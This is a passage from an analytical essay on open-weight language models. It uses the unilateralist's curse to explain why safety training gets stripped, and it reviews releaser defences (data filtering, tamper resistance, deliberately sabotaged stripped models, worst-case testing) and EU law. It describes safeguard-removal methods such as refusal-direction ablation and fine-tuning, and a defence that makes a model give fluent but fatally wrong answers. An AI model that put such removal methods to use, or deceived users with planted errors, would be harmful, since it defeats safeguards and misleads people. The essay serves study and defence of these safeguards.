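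People often use the term more loosely. The forum post *AI Trained on 4Chan Becomes ‘Hate Speech Machine’* suggests, as a case study of the curse, a model that the researcher and YouTuber Yannic Kilcher trained on 3.3 million threads from a notoriously toxic message board and then deployed on the same board. One person was certainly enough to do this, but it fits the strict sense of the curse only if Kilcher acted for the common good and misjudged it.

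The unilateralist's curse also doesn't describe the hospital technician in the Alder example, but for a different reason. The technician made no judgement about safety training. Accidental losses of this kind can happen without an extreme optimist, and their number grows with the number of people who fine-tune.

Producers' decisions aren't independent either. According to 10a Labs, nobody published a model made with the leading automated software in October 2025, but in November people published 132, more than half of that month's new models with safety training removed. The software made removal easier for everyone at once, and so many separate judgements about safety training are unlikely to have changed in the same month by coincidence.

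Correlated errors make it less likely that anyone acts. If half of the variance in people's errors comes from something they share, such as reading the same arguments, then with V* = −3 the chance that at least one of 1,000 people acts falls from 74% to about 17%. For 100 people, it falls from 13% to about 6%. The average number of people who act stays at about 1.35 per thousand, so when somebody does act, it is more likely that several others do too, and stripped models do seem to arrive in clusters.

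The model also concerns a single act, whereas producers face many. Removing safety training from a weak chat model has a different value from removing it from the most capable open model available, and a person could reasonably favour one and oppose the other. Each new release gives everyone another chance to make a mistake. If 100 people consider each of ten equally harmful acts, and all the errors are independent, the chance that at least one act goes ahead is 74%, the same as when 1,000 people consider one such act.

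For any one model, the first good copy stripped of its safety training matters much more than the hundredth. This partly fits the theory, in which it matters only whether anyone acts. It also means that most producers make very little difference. Someone who strips a popular model after others have done so adds almost nothing to what people can do, unless the new version is noticeably better or easier to run. For large models, a redistributor usually has to decide to act as well.

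N in the formula should include everyone who could have removed a model's safety training, whether or not they did. The roughly thousand known producers are only the people who did, and nobody has counted those who chose not to. If each person had the 0.135% chance of acting from the worked example, about 780,000 people would have to have considered it to yield 1,055 producers. If only 10,000 people had considered it, the chance for each would be over 10%. The count of producers is consistent with either, so we can't tell from it whether producers are rare optimists or fairly typical of people with the means.

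### What is left of the formula

The calculation doesn't depend on anyone making an error. People differ in how much they value an uncensored model, how much they worry about misuse and how much effort they will put in. Each person therefore has some threshold for acting, and p can simply be the chance that a randomly chosen person with the means would pass theirs. As long as these thresholds vary independently, the chance that somebody acts is

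P = 1 − (1 − p)^N

If one person in a thousand would strip the safety training from a given model, the chance that somebody does is 63% among 1,000 people and over 99% among 5,000. The result is the same whether that person is a mistaken altruist, a novelist or a criminal.

The claim that the act happens too often is harder to defend. One comment on the essay *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good*, published on the forum LessWrong, points out that when people have fundamentally different values, it no longer follows that someone will act more often than they should. The crime novelist may have judged the value of Alder-Free perfectly well by the novelist's own standards. Anyone who says it should not exist has to argue that the harm to other people outweighs what the novelist gained. The formula can't support that argument, because it predicts only that stripped models will appear.

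### The principle of conformity

Bostrom and colleagues propose a remedy they call the principle of conformity. When people are acting for the common good and any one of them could act alone, each should become less willing to do so, by just enough that the group would no longer be biased towards acting if everyone did the same. The paper describes three ways of doing this.

People can share their information and reasoning before anyone decides. This works best when they know who the others are, but thousands of people on Hugging Face are strangers to each other. When the dispute is about whether to publish something dangerous, sharing information can also spread the very details that some of them want to withhold. And people who have heard the same arguments often still disagree.

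Alternatively, each person can adjust their own estimate without consulting the others. Suppose two people could act and one is inclined to. That person's decision matters only if the other has decided not to act, and the other's refusal is some evidence that the act is a bad idea. So the first person should estimate the act's value on the assumption that they are the more optimistic of the two, much as an experienced bidder offers less than an item seems to be worth.

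Bostrom and colleagues calculate how large the adjustment should be when both the true values of possible acts and the errors in people's estimates follow standard normal distributions. If only one person can act, they should do so whenever their estimate is above zero. If two people can act, each should do so only if their estimate is above 0.54. With four people the threshold is 1, and it continues to rise as the number of people grows.

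A higher threshold would make a big difference if everybody used it. In the example with 1,000 people and V* = −3, requiring an estimate of at least 1, which is the right threshold for a group of only four, cuts the chance that somebody acts from 74% to about 3%. If a tenth of the people ignored the rule and kept acting on any estimate above zero, the chance would rise to about 15%. The people who ignore the rule are also likely to be the keenest to act.

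Under the third approach, people keep their own beliefs but defer to the group when they act. Even an arbitrary rule, such as letting the tallest person decide, would remove the bias, because the group would then be no more inclined to act than one typical member. More realistic options are to follow existing laws and customs, hold a majority vote, or imagine how such a vote would go and abide by the result.

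Holding a vote requires deciding who should take part. Bostrom and colleagues consider limiting it to those able to act, but note that this could exclude people who never acquired the ability because they thought the act was wrong. A vote among people who know how to remove safety training could well favour removing it, while a vote among everyone the resulting model might affect could go against it. Automation has made more people able to remove safety training, but they still differ in whether they want to.

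Majorities are also less reliable when their members make the same mistakes. *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* (2026) calculates the effect for groups of AI models that are each right 80% of the time. Using correlations measured between open-weight models from different families, it finds that even a majority vote among infinitely many models would make 21% to 90% as many errors as a single model. Human hobbyists may be less alike, but the opinions of a hundred people who learned their views from the same forum should count for much less than a hundred independent ones.

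All of these approaches work only if the people involved care about the common good and realise they are in this kind of situation. Many producers probably meet neither condition. Someone who wants the model for fraud, for example, has no reason to hold back for the sake of the group.

### A student who held back

In an early case involving language models, the remedy worked on one person but failed overall. In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2 but withheld the largest version, which had 1.5 billion parameters, because it was concerned about malicious use. Connor Leahy, a student, tried to reproduce that version using free computing from Google and planned to publish the result on 1 July.

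As *The Hacker Learns to Trust* recounts, Leahy first published some 11,000 words of reasons and asked people to argue against them. An hour's conversation with OpenAI staff was friendly but did not settle the matter. A researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute then persuaded Leahy that AI researchers needed a habit of respecting one another's safety concerns before somebody built something truly dangerous. Leahy withheld the model but still stood by most of the original argument. This is very close to Bostrom and colleagues' advice to "comply in action, defy in thought".

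The copy turned out to be weaker than even the smallest version OpenAI had released, so withholding it had less of a downside than it might have. Leahy's *Addendum* on the model's quality nevertheless argues for caution with any set of weights, because someone could use them to build a better model with a good deal less computing.

Two master's students at Brown University had made no such commitment. *OpenGPT-2*, by Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues, describes how the pair, with no previous experience of language modelling, used about $50,000 of cloud computing to build a replica that performed about as well as the original on most tests. They published it because they reasoned that many other people could do the same, and that such models were the best available way to detect machine-written text. OpenAI released its own full version later that year, also to help with detection, according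 to its *GPT-2 1.5B release*.

Leahy was a very good candidate for the principle of conformity because Leahy cared about the consequences, announced the plan in advance and asked to be proved wrong. Even so, persuading Leahy took a public debate and several people's time. Doing the same for each of the thousand or more people who strip safety training from models today would be impractical, and the effort would fail if it missed even one. It is also unclear whether the Brown students made a mistake, since GPT-2 seems to have done little harm, so the value of releasing it may have been positive.

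### Applying it to the first release

The formula is probably more useful to the original releaser, who can estimate what strangers will do between them without knowing who they are. Let B be the benefit of a release, H the harm it adds once a stripped copy exists, and q the chance that such a copy appears. If the model does no serious harm while its safety training is intact, the release is worthwhile when

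B > qH

The illustrative numbers below are expected values of a release, B − qH, with B = 10 and two levels of harm.

| Chance of a stripped copy (q) | Value if H = 30 | Value if H = 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | +4 | +9 |
| 0.74 | −12.2 | +6.3 |
| 0.99 | −19.7 | +5.05 |

With H = 30, the company should release the model only if q, the probability that somebody removes its safety training, is below 1/3. If strangers behave as in the worked example, q reaches 1/3 when about 300 people are able to remove it. A company could be right about the benefits, the harm and the good sense of its typical user, and still make a bad decision because it considered the chance that one user would remove the training instead of the chance that any of them would.

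With H = 5, the release is worthwhile even if a stripped copy is certain. For popular models q is already close to 1, so the comparison is roughly between B and H. Disagreements about releasing such a model are therefore mostly about how much harm a stripped version would add. A less popular model, or one whose safety training is unusually hard to remove, could have a much lower q.

A single value of H doesn't capture the differences between the people who get the model. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) works through a fuller version that accounts for them. Sophisticated attackers can remove the safety training themselves, so it doesn't protect against them. It can still deter opportunists, who would misuse a model only if doing so took little effort. This deterrence lasts as long as a copy without the safety training is harder to find or use than the original, and redistributors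 are working to remove that difference.

Commey also considers how soon each group would have obtained a similar model anyway. In the baseline case, sophisticated attackers find a substitute after an assumed average of 1.05 years and defenders after 1.43 years. On those figures, a release raises the attackers' chance of having the capability a year later by 39 percentage points and the defenders' by 50. Opportunists with no other source owe nearly all of their chance to the release. Withholding the model would therefore delay defenders more than sophisticated attackers, but it would delay opportunists most.

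The balance depends on which attackers do the damage. EleutherAI's *Why Release a Large Language Model?* argues that the most dangerous 1% of actors probably cause more than 99% of it, and that nobody can keep the technology from them. (Leahy went on to co-found EleutherAI, which publishes open models.) If that is right, H is small for most releases. H is larger if cheap tools let many unskilled people do moderate damage, as recent hacking cases suggest they might. Commey compares four policies, from controlled access to almost unrestricted weights, and finds that each is best for some values of the inputs. The results also vary a lot with the range of values allowed, so a releaser would have to measure the inputs before using the model to choose a policy.

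The curse also affects the first release directly. Özcan and colleagues observe that the decision to publish weights rests solely on the developer's judgement, without shared standards. If several companies have equally capable models, the one with the lowest estimate of H, or of q, will tend to publish first. This may be a better example of the curse than anything producers do. There are few such companies, they know who the others are, most of them say they want to benefit everyone, and each is considering much the same act. If there are four, each should want its estimate of the net benefit to be well above zero before publishing. The companies also compete with one another, so self-interest can distort the result here too.

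### Is the curse mostly good?

Bostrom and colleagues acknowledge a serious objection to the principle of conformity. It isn't clear that the principle would have done more good than harm if everyone had followed it throughout history, because much of what people now regard as progress began with someone defying the majority. For example, Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, which revealed how badly the Vietnam War was going, although most colleagues with access to them presumably thought it wrong to do so. In the 2013 version, they also admit it is embarrassing that the principle seems to imply Galileo should have obeyed the Church.

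"The Unilateralist's Curse" offers several replies. People may remember the successes of lone dissenters better than their failures. Other pressures, such as deference to authority, may have suppressed independent action so strongly that the curse happened to bring it closer to the right level. The 2013 version adds that humanity may just have been lucky. Many apparently separate gambles on new knowledge could have been one large bet on science, which paid off.

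The second reply matters most for open models, because it implies that the principle does harm wherever people are already too reluctant to act alone. Producers of stripped models don't seem too reluctant. Stripping a model is now easy and cheap, and it rarely has consequences for the person who does it. Companies deciding whether to publish weights face more deterrents, including lawsuits, bad publicity and the loss of paying customers. So it is easier to argue that there are too many stripped models than that there are too many open releases.

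*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* goes further than this concession. It argues that conformity, punishment and the difficulty of improving anything already hold people back in most areas. It adds that where special caution makes sense, as with weapons technology, the dangers are widely understood and well-meaning individuals are only a minor part of the problem. It advises arguing from specific harms instead of invoking the curse, which is good advice for stripped models because the formula can't show that V* is negative. The point about well-meaning individuals is less reassuring, because somebody will strip the model whether or not they mean well. Several commenters objected that past experience is a poor guide when technology allows one person to do something global and irreversible.

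Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, accepts the theory but thinks institutions often make the curse harmless. A researcher who finds a promising malaria drug with possible side effects should pass it on for further testing, even if rival researchers would not, because later stages of drug development exist to catch the dangers. Markets similarly benefit when entrepreneurs try ideas that most people think worthless. Armstrong sees the curse as important for rare disasters, poorly regulated areas and new technologies, and gives future AI, as opposed to the AI of 2016, as an example of all three.

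Derivative models go through few such later stages. Nobody has to approve an upload before other people download it. Armstrong thought that small companies needed to worry less than large ones because governments could more easily regulate away a small company's products afterwards, but a hobbyist's model with its safety training removed can be as hard to withdraw as a large company's release. The main remaining checks are those that banks, laboratories and others apply later.

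Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights* is more confident that society will correct itself. It accepts that anybody can retrain released weights to do harm, but expects the harm to start small. AI would make bioterrorists twice as effective before it made them a thousand times as effective, and governments would react to the first deaths, probably too strongly. The post argues that campaigning for restrictions before then would use up political support that other risks need more. The main weakness of this argument, which the post acknowledges, is that bioterrorism is so rare, and AI is improving so fast, that there may be no small attack to serve as a warning. A ban imposed after an attack could also stop only future releases.

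Conformity also has drawbacks. Bostrom and colleagues pointed out in 2013 that it could help groups that are already powerful to coordinate. If a few AI companies agreed that publishing weights was too dangerous, they would be protecting their own position as well as the public. The curse can also work in reverse. If any one of many people can block something, the most pessimistic person decides, and too little gets done. A rule that let any company or regulator veto a release would have this problem.

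Much of the value of open models also comes from independent decisions. Suppose 1,000 people each try to adapt a model for summarising medical notes, and the quality of the results is normally distributed. The best of the thousand will be about 3.2 standard deviations above average, compared with 1.5 for the best of ten. The unilateralist's curse involves the same arithmetic, but here the extreme result is one people want. In *Economies of Open Intelligence*, 21% of downloads go to models made by supervised fine-tuning and another 16% to models whose makers continued the pre-training, although the original developers probably made some of these.

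People can ignore the 999 worse versions, so failed attempts at something useful waste little besides the makers' time. A criminal choosing among models stripped of safety training can also take the best and ignore the rest, and the victims have no say in the choice. More independent makers therefore increase both the benefit and the harm, and an original releaser who publishes weights for the benefit has little control over who attempts to cause harm.

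## Can the original releaser make safety last?

The releaser controls everything about a model until it publishes the weights. Before then, it can leave dangerous material out of the training data, train the model to resist alteration, test the worst version that strangers could make, or plan a staged release. Some of these measures lower q, the chance that somebody produces a copy with the safety training removed, and others lower H, the harm that such a copy adds. The best evidence is for a measure that lowers H, but most of that evidence concerns biology, whereas the best-documented misuse of open models so far is hacking.

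### Leaving dangerous material out

Ordinary safety training leaves a model's knowledge in place, so removing that training can make it available again. Filtering the text for the main training run is meant to leave much less harmful knowledge in the model. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this thoroughly in *Deep Ignorance*. They trained several language models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters, on 550 billion tokens (word fragments). One model's training text was unfiltered. For the others, the researchers first removed biology documents that might help someone make a weapon.

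A keyword search flagged every document that contained at least two terms from a list. The strictest filter discarded all the flagged documents, which were 8% to 9% of the total. A milder version used a small text classifier to check the flagged documents from the last stage of training and kept the harmless ones, so only about 5% of the documents at that stage were discarded. Filtering used less than 1% as much computing as training.

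The filtered models scored much lower on the dangerous topics, no better than chance on one of the two main tests, and about as well as the unfiltered model on other subjects. O'Brien and colleagues then fine-tuned them on the missing material. The models resisted this training for 10,000 steps, or small adjustments of the weights, and about 300 million tokens. That is more than ten times what the best defences added after the main training run could withstand. Fine-tuning on unrelated, harmless text restored none of the dangerous knowledge, so a maker is unlikely to bring it back by accident.

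Ten thousand steps is still not much for a determined attacker. The researchers' run took about 17 hours on two chips, and anyone equipped to do a hundred steps could do thousands. O'Brien and colleagues think the harder part would be finding good text to train on. They used an existing research collection of 24,453 documents, which had cost more than $200,000 to make, including its tests. But a dataset is as easy to copy as a model, so one person who compiled and published a suitable collection would remove this obstacle for everyone. 10a Labs has already found malicious datasets on Hugging Face.

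Filtering training data seems to work better on larger models. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, removed individual words and phrases instead of whole documents, using medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject. Their largest model, with 1.8 billion parameters, was as poor at predicting medical text as an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of the computing. Removing whole documents had a much smaller effect, equivalent to cutting the computing to about one-thirtieth. The filtered models also learned to refuse medical questions better than an unfiltered one, which eases the worry that a model has to understand a danger before it can refuse to help with it.

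A figure like 7,000 describes the model as released and is a poor guide to how much work it takes to restore the knowledge. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) measured that work directly, again using medicine, by counting how many tokens of medical papers a model had to train on before it could predict such papers as well as an unfiltered model. They also tested their own method, suppression, which filters documents and also periodically trains the model to get worse at medical text during the main training run. The table gives the results in millions of tokens. "Unlearning" means trying to erase the subject from a filtered model after the main training run.

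| Parameters | Document filtering | Word-level filtering | Unlearning | Suppression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 113 million | 0.13 | 0.16 | 0.17 | 0.39 |
| 224 million | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.17 | 0.47 |
| 521 million | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.16 | 1.58 |
| 1,030 million | 0.10 | 0.23 | 0.15 | 2.09 |

At the largest model size, undoing suppression took 2.09 million tokens of text, 20 times as much as undoing document filtering alone. That is still only about 0.01% of the text in the model's main training run, or roughly the length of twenty books, compared with about one book for document filtering. Suppression also did slightly more damage to the model's knowledge of biology, the nearest subject that Glarou and Jaggi wanted to keep.

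This looks far worse for filtering than the 300 million tokens in *Deep Ignorance*, probably in part because the two teams measured different things. A model can get better at predicting medical papers by learning their vocabulary and style, whereas O'Brien and colleagues tested their models on factual questions. Such questions are a better guide to danger, so their result deserves more weight. But even their models were less than a hundredth of the size of GLM-5.2, one of the leading open models.

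### What filtering leaves exposed

A model that lacks some knowledge can still use it when somebody supplies it. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on biology papers, and the filtered models answered well when given the relevant abstract with each question. A model with web search could find such papers itself. O'Brien and colleagues reply that a person with the same search tool could also find them, so the model may add little. That seems right for a trained biologist, but a beginner might need the model to explain them.

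Another defence, circuit breaking, partly covers this gap. This form of training disrupts a model's internal processing of a harmful subject, and it kept the models from using the abstracts. But fine-tuning on harmless text quickly undid it on an unfiltered model, and no combination of defences held up when the researchers both fine-tuned a model and gave it the information.

Filtering also works better for removing knowledge than for preventing harmful behaviour. Few documents explain how to modify a virus, but a model can be abusive, or try to help with a crime, without any specialised knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that this is why earlier attempts to filter out toxic text had disappointing results. Hacking raises a different problem, because attackers and defenders need many of the same skills. Casper and colleagues consider it an open question whether filtering can limit attackers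 without also limiting defenders. Filtering is the most durable safeguard, but it may therefore do little to prevent the kinds of misuse that are best documented.

Weak filtering of training data may achieve very little. Besides filtering gpt-oss's training data, OpenAI roughly halved the amount it used from several biology datasets. OpenAI researchers Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) compared gpt-oss with o4-mini in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*. o4-mini is a closed model of similar general ability whose biology data OpenAI had not reduced in this way. After the researchers trained both models to stop refusing, the two did about equally well on biology. The comparison is rough because the models differ in other ways, but it suggests that gpt-oss without its refusals exposes more biological knowledge than one would expect given OpenAI's filtering.

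Developers of specialised biological models rely on filtering too. The training data for Evo 2, a genome model, excluded viruses that infect animals, plants and other organisms with complex cells, and the data for ESM3-open excluded many viral proteins. According to *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026), nobody had tested how well this safeguard resists tampering in such models. There is some reason to doubt that filtering lasts in image generators, since people use adapters to add sexual content that developers left out.

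Filtering has to happen before the main training run, so it can't help with models that are already public. If an unfiltered model of similar ability is available, someone who wants the missing knowledge will use that one. A developer therefore gains most from filtering a model more capable than any earlier open model.

### Making refusals harder to remove

Researchers have proposed dozens of ways to make a model keep refusing after someone alters it. Work published in 2026 broke several of them. In *TamperBench*, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) got all 21 open models they tested, including five with such defences, to answer harmful requests with little loss of ability. Casper and colleagues note that designers often report that their defences withstand fine-tuning on thousands of examples or more, while the best defence in other researchers' tests withstood several hundred steps of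 fine-tuning.

Safety pretraining, which builds safety into the main training run, may do better against refusal-direction ablation, one method of removing a model's safety training. Agnihotri and colleagues studied this method and found that models with several safety measures held up best. They could separate the effects of those measures because one project had released six versions of the same 1.7-billion-parameter model. The first version was trained on unfiltered text and the second only on text rated safe. For the third, the developers also rewrote unsafe passages as educational or cautionary ones. One further version added tags marking harmful content, another added examples of refusals, and the last combined all these measures.

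Before ablation, the version with rewritten passages but no tags or refusals declined more harmful requests than any other. Ablation removed many of those refusals, but the version that combined everything lost hardly any. A developer who tested the models only before ablation would have chosen one of the more fragile ones.

The project's models still answered harmless requests, so over-refusal was not a significant problem. The main drawback is that the developer has to prepare the data in advance and can't add this protection to a finished model. The study is also limited because it used only 50 harmful requests and didn't test fine-tuning. O'Brien and colleagues did fine-tune models from the same project, and found that the filtered versions were not consistently more resistant than unfiltered ones.

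Protection against ablation alone might still be useful, because the automated software behind more than half of new stripped models uses ablation. If the software stopped working on a model, producers would have to go back to fine-tuning, and some would presumably not bother. Others would try to improve the software, and a single success would be enough to defeat the protection.

### Spoiling the stripped model

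In *Fool's Gold*, Russinovich (2026) assumes that somebody will remove a model's refusals and tries to make the altered model untrustworthy. The released model behaves normally and refuses dangerous requests. During training, the developer simulates the removal of its refusals and teaches the altered model to give fluent answers with a critical detail wrong. Someone who removes the refusals gets what looks like competent help and can't easily tell which answers will fail.

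Russinovich, who works at Microsoft, tried this on eight models from five families, and seven met the targets set in advance. Once stripped of their refusals, those seven gave fatally flawed answers, meaning procedures that would fail as written, to between 51% and 90% of hazardous chemical and biological requests. Stripped models without the defence also make mistakes, so the defence's effect is the increase over their rate, which was 27 to 84 percentage points. An AI model did most of the marking. Adjusting for a human expert's judgements roughly halves the estimated improvement, but it remains substantial.

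The defence works much less well against someone patient enough to compare many answers to the same request. Comparing 64 answers produced a fully usable procedure for 8% of the requests tested on Qwen3-14B, but for 63% on Qwen3.5-27B. Fine-tuning on information from another source also weakened the defence, and in one model it reduced the share of fatally flawed answers from 83% to 30%. The defence has no effect on someone who gets around refusals by rewording a request, because the model is then still in its normal state. It is also useless if an undefended version of the same model is already public.

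Training the defense into one 31-billion-parameter model took about 30 hours. The drawbacks for ordinary users of the released model are small but uneven. Refusals and general abilities hardly changed, but the defended gpt-oss-20b stated wrong details of harmless laboratory protocols about five percentage points more often, even with its refusals intact. A procedure that fails can still be dangerous. Reviewers judged that 6.9% of the defended models' answers might have increased the hazard, compared with 1.3% of the naturally flawed answers from undefended models.

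The harm may be greater for people who use derivatives. Suppose the company had trained Alder in this way. The novelist strips it and gets a poisoning scene with a chemical error, which hardly matters. The student then merges the novelist's model with the hospital's, hoping for reliable medical knowledge. If the trained errors survive the merge, the student could get wrong answers stated confidently and without warning. This is speculative, but Russinovich found that the errors spread to other kinds of step-by-step requests outside chemistry and biology.

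Russinovich has not released any of the defended models, and argues that a release would need a notice on the model card and a signal that warns users of altered versions. The people most at risk are the least likely to see a notice, because model cards get shorter with each generation of derivatives. The method could mislead legitimate users, including security researchers who need a model without refusals, and this is a strong reason not to use it widely yet.

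### Testing the worst derivative first

Before releasing gpt-oss, OpenAI tried to find out what a well-resourced attacker could turn it into. Wallace and colleagues imagined a skilled team that had a seven-figure dollar budget for computing and could collect specialist data. This team could do extensive further training but couldn't build a comparable model from scratch.

The researchers first trained gpt-oss-120b to stop refusing, which brought its refusal rate close to zero without harming its general abilities. They then trained one version to be as capable as possible at biology, using specialist data and a web browser, and another at hacking, using practice challenges. They compared these versions with the open models DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking, and with OpenAI's closed model o3 as a higher benchmark. OpenAI had judged o3 to be below its "High" level of risk. In biology,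 a model reaches that level if it can give beginners meaningful help towards creating a known threat.

On OpenAI's four biology tests, the altered gpt-oss was generally the most capable of the open models, often by a small margin. It narrowly beat o3 on one test and did worse on the other three. SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risks, ran further tests in which the altered model performed about as well as o3 and three to five points better than DeepSeek's model with a browser. It was still worse than human experts at finding errors in laboratory protocols.

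The hacking version barely improved. On simulated networks, every model failed every task unless the researchers gave it hints. The original gpt-oss had never refused the hacking tasks, so removing refusals made no difference there.

OpenAI asked whether an attacker could bring gpt-oss to the High level, and whether releasing it would significantly advance what open models could do in biology. Its internal Safety Advisory Group concluded that even the altered models did not reach High. On the second question, OpenAI found that another open model already scored at or near gpt-oss's level on most of the biology tests.

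Wallace and colleagues did not give the rival models the same extra training, which probably makes the test stricter by exaggerating gpt-oss's lead. Other limitations could have caused the test to miss a danger. The researchers used fairly little training data and simple software tools, and they didn't try restoring the biological text that OpenAI had filtered out. Some results had margins of error of several percentage points. The test also shows only what OpenAI could achieve in the summer of 2025, while attackers can keep applying better methods to the same weights for years. Wallace and colleagues accept that small steps could add up over a series of releases, and say that developers should consider a model's absolute risk as well as its marginal risk.

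Smaller developers could run much of this test. Most of the improvement in biology came from removing refusals, which is cheap, and from adding the browser. A developer that can't afford OpenAI's full exercise could still remove the refusals from its own model, give it a search tool and run the standard tests on the result. Many developers publish only the refusal rate of the intact model, which reveals very little about what its derivatives will be able to do.

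Other developers have been slow to follow. Özcan and colleagues note that DeepSeek and Alibaba released models of similar ability within weeks of gpt-oss without presenting comparable evaluations. Casper and colleagues examined the documentation for ten models released between January and October 2025, the most downloaded from each of ten leading developers, and found that only OpenAI reported testing of this kind. As of their March 2026 paper, they knew of no other leading open model that had been tested this way before release. Some developers may have run tests without publishing them, but outsiders can't take those into account.

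### Staged release and provenance

A developer that is unsure about a model can first limit access to a trial with selected users or an API, watch for unexpected uses, and improve the safeguards before publishing the weights. This worked only partly for GPT-2, because the Brown students published their replica before OpenAI released the largest version.

A developer can also limit access to a model by keeping part of the network on its own servers, tying the model to approved hardware, or encrypting it. Casper and colleagues find problems with each method. Users may be able to reconstruct the missing part if it is small, and sending data to and from the developer's servers slows the model down. Secure hardware is too expensive for many users. The relevant kind of encryption is practical only for models with tens of millions of parameters, which are thousands of times smaller than gpt-oss-120b.

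Özcan and colleagues propose stricter conditions for more capable models, with some weights available only to verified users. If those users receive the whole file, any one of them can leak it. If each of 300 recipients independently had a one-in-a-thousand chance of leaking it, the chance of at least one leak would be 26%. A less cautious rival could also publish a comparable model first.

After release, provenance methods can help show where a derivative came from. One method hides a watermark, a kind of signature, in the model. According to Casper and colleagues, watermarks meant to identify a model's output can become undetectable after fine-tuning, merging or quantization. Another method compares two models' weights for signs of common descent. Covering all of Hugging Face this way would take millions of comparisons, and the methods Casper and colleagues reviewed didn't handle merges.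 The company behind Alder might therefore be able to identify Alder-Clinic as a descendant but not Alder-Blend.

A third method would let a developer prove how it trained a model, so that outsiders could check a claim that it left out certain data, for example. It currently requires too much computation to be practical for large models. None of the ten developers in Casper and colleagues' survey reported using tamper-resistant training, or using staged release or provenance methods for safety. Six mentioned selecting safer data, but two of those gave it three sentences or fewer.

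### Fewer people or less harm

Tamper-resistant training reduces the number of people able to remove a model's refusals, which helps a lot only if very few are left. Suppose again that one capable person in a thousand would strip a given model. If a defence cuts the number of capable people from 1,000 to 100, the chance that somebody strips it falls from 63% to about 10%. If 50,000 people could do it and the defence stops nine in ten, the chance stays above 99%. For a popular model, this training mostly delays stripped versions, and redistributors can shorten that delay once somebody succeeds.

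Filtering mainly reduces the harm of a bad decision, because every stripped copy lacks the same knowledge no matter how many people make one. *Fool's Gold* aims for the same effect, less reliably and with more risk to bystanders. When removal is almost certain, reducing the harm matters more than reducing the chance of removal. In the earlier example, lowering the chance of a stripped copy from 99% to 74% still left the expected harm greater than the benefit, whereas lowering the harm from 30 to 5 made the release worthwhile. Those numbers are invented, and no one has yet shown that a filter reduces real harm by that much.

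Worst-case testing and provenance only inform the releaser. Testing is much more valuable because the developer gets the results while it can still withhold the weights. Provenance can show which derivatives came from the developer's model, but by then the developer cannot recall them. Staged release also informs the developer, and until the weights are public it limits how many people can make their own decisions about the model. For a developer that intends to publish, the most useful combination is probably to filter the most dangerous biology out of the training data and then test a version of the finished model with its safety training removed. For hacking, where filtering may not work, the decision to release depends much more on the test.

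## Whom does the law hold responsible for a derivative model?

Under the main AI laws in force in the European Union and the United States in December 2026, hardly anyone has a duty to ensure that a derivative keeps its safety training. The original releaser has safety duties only if its model is very large, and most people who alter or republish models have none. Anyone who commits a crime with a derivative is guilty of it, as with any other tool. A victim may also be able to sue someone earlier in the supply chain, and the EU's rules on such claims change on 9 December 2026.

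### What the AI Act requires of the original releaser

The EU's AI Act regulates "providers", who put general-purpose AI models on the EU market under their own name. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) count a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 arithmetic operations and it can generate language, images or video, unless it can do only a narrow range of tasks. Uploading a model to a public repository puts it on the market. The provider is then the developer, not the hosting site, wherever the developer is based.

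Under the EU AI Act, providers of general-purpose models have had four basic duties since 2 August 2025. They must keep technical documentation for regulators, give information to companies that build on the model, have a policy for complying with copyright law, and publish a summary of the training data. A July 2026 amendment postponed several other parts of the Act, but Pearce, a lawyer at K&L Gates, notes that the provisions on general-purpose models stayed on schedule.

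None of these four duties concerns what a model refuses to do. Safety duties apply only to models with "systemic risk", which the law presumes when training took more than 10^25 operations. The Commission can designate others. Providers of these models must evaluate them, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against cyberattack.

OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b probably falls below that line. Its main training run took 2.1 million chip-hours, and a top data-centre chip of the time could do about 10^15 operations a second at the usual precision, which gives at most 7.6 × 10^24 operations. The Commission also counts later training, so the model could still be above the line. If it is below, these rules did not require OpenAI to test a version of the model with its safety training removed, although OpenAI did more of this testing on its own model than any other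 developer.

Providers of open-source models are partly exempt. They don't have to produce the two kinds of documentation or, if based outside the EU, appoint a representative there. They still need the copyright policy and the training summary, because publishing weights reveals little about the training data. The exemption doesn't cover models with systemic risk, so a company that releases the weights of such a model has the same duties as one that keeps them private.

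To qualify, the provider must publish the weights with information about the model's architecture and use, make no money from the model, and let anyone use, modify and redistribute it. The European Commission accepts licence terms about attribution and about sharing derivatives on similar terms, but no other restrictions on use. A licence that forbids sexually explicit uses, as Gemma's does, would therefore seem to disqualify a model. This is slightly perverse, because a releaser would face more paperwork for trying to restrict misuse through its licence.

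### When a modifier becomes a provider

Someone who modifies a general-purpose model can become the provider of the modified model. The Commission's test is whether the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. Its practical indicator is whether the modification used more than a third as much computing as training the original.

The usual estimate of training computing is

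C ≈ 6 × N × D

where N is the number of parameters and D the number of tokens. For each token, the network does about two operations per parameter to make its prediction and about four more to work out how the parameter should change. Suppose a model has 24 billion parameters, like the one that a company paid a producer to strip, and that its developer trained it on 8 trillion tokens.

| Step | Calculation | Operations |
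|---|---|---|
| Original training | 6 × (24 × 10^9) × (8 × 10^12) | 1.2 × 10^24 |
| Threshold for a modifier | One third of the above | 3.8 × 10^23 |
| Fine-tuning on 10 million tokens | 6 × (24 × 10^9) × 10^7 | 1.4 × 10^18 |

The threshold is about 270,000 times the compute used for the fine-tuning. N is the same in both calculations and cancels out, so the test depends only on the amount of text. To reach the threshold, the modifier would have to train the model on about 2.7 trillion tokens instead of 10 million, which is roughly a hundred books.

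Modifiers who can't find out or estimate how much compute was used to train the original model use a fixed threshold instead. For a model without systemic risk, that threshold is a third of 10^23 floating-point operations, and the fine-tuning in the example still used only about 1/23,000 of it. Refusal-direction ablation and quantization are even further below the threshold because they involve almost no training.

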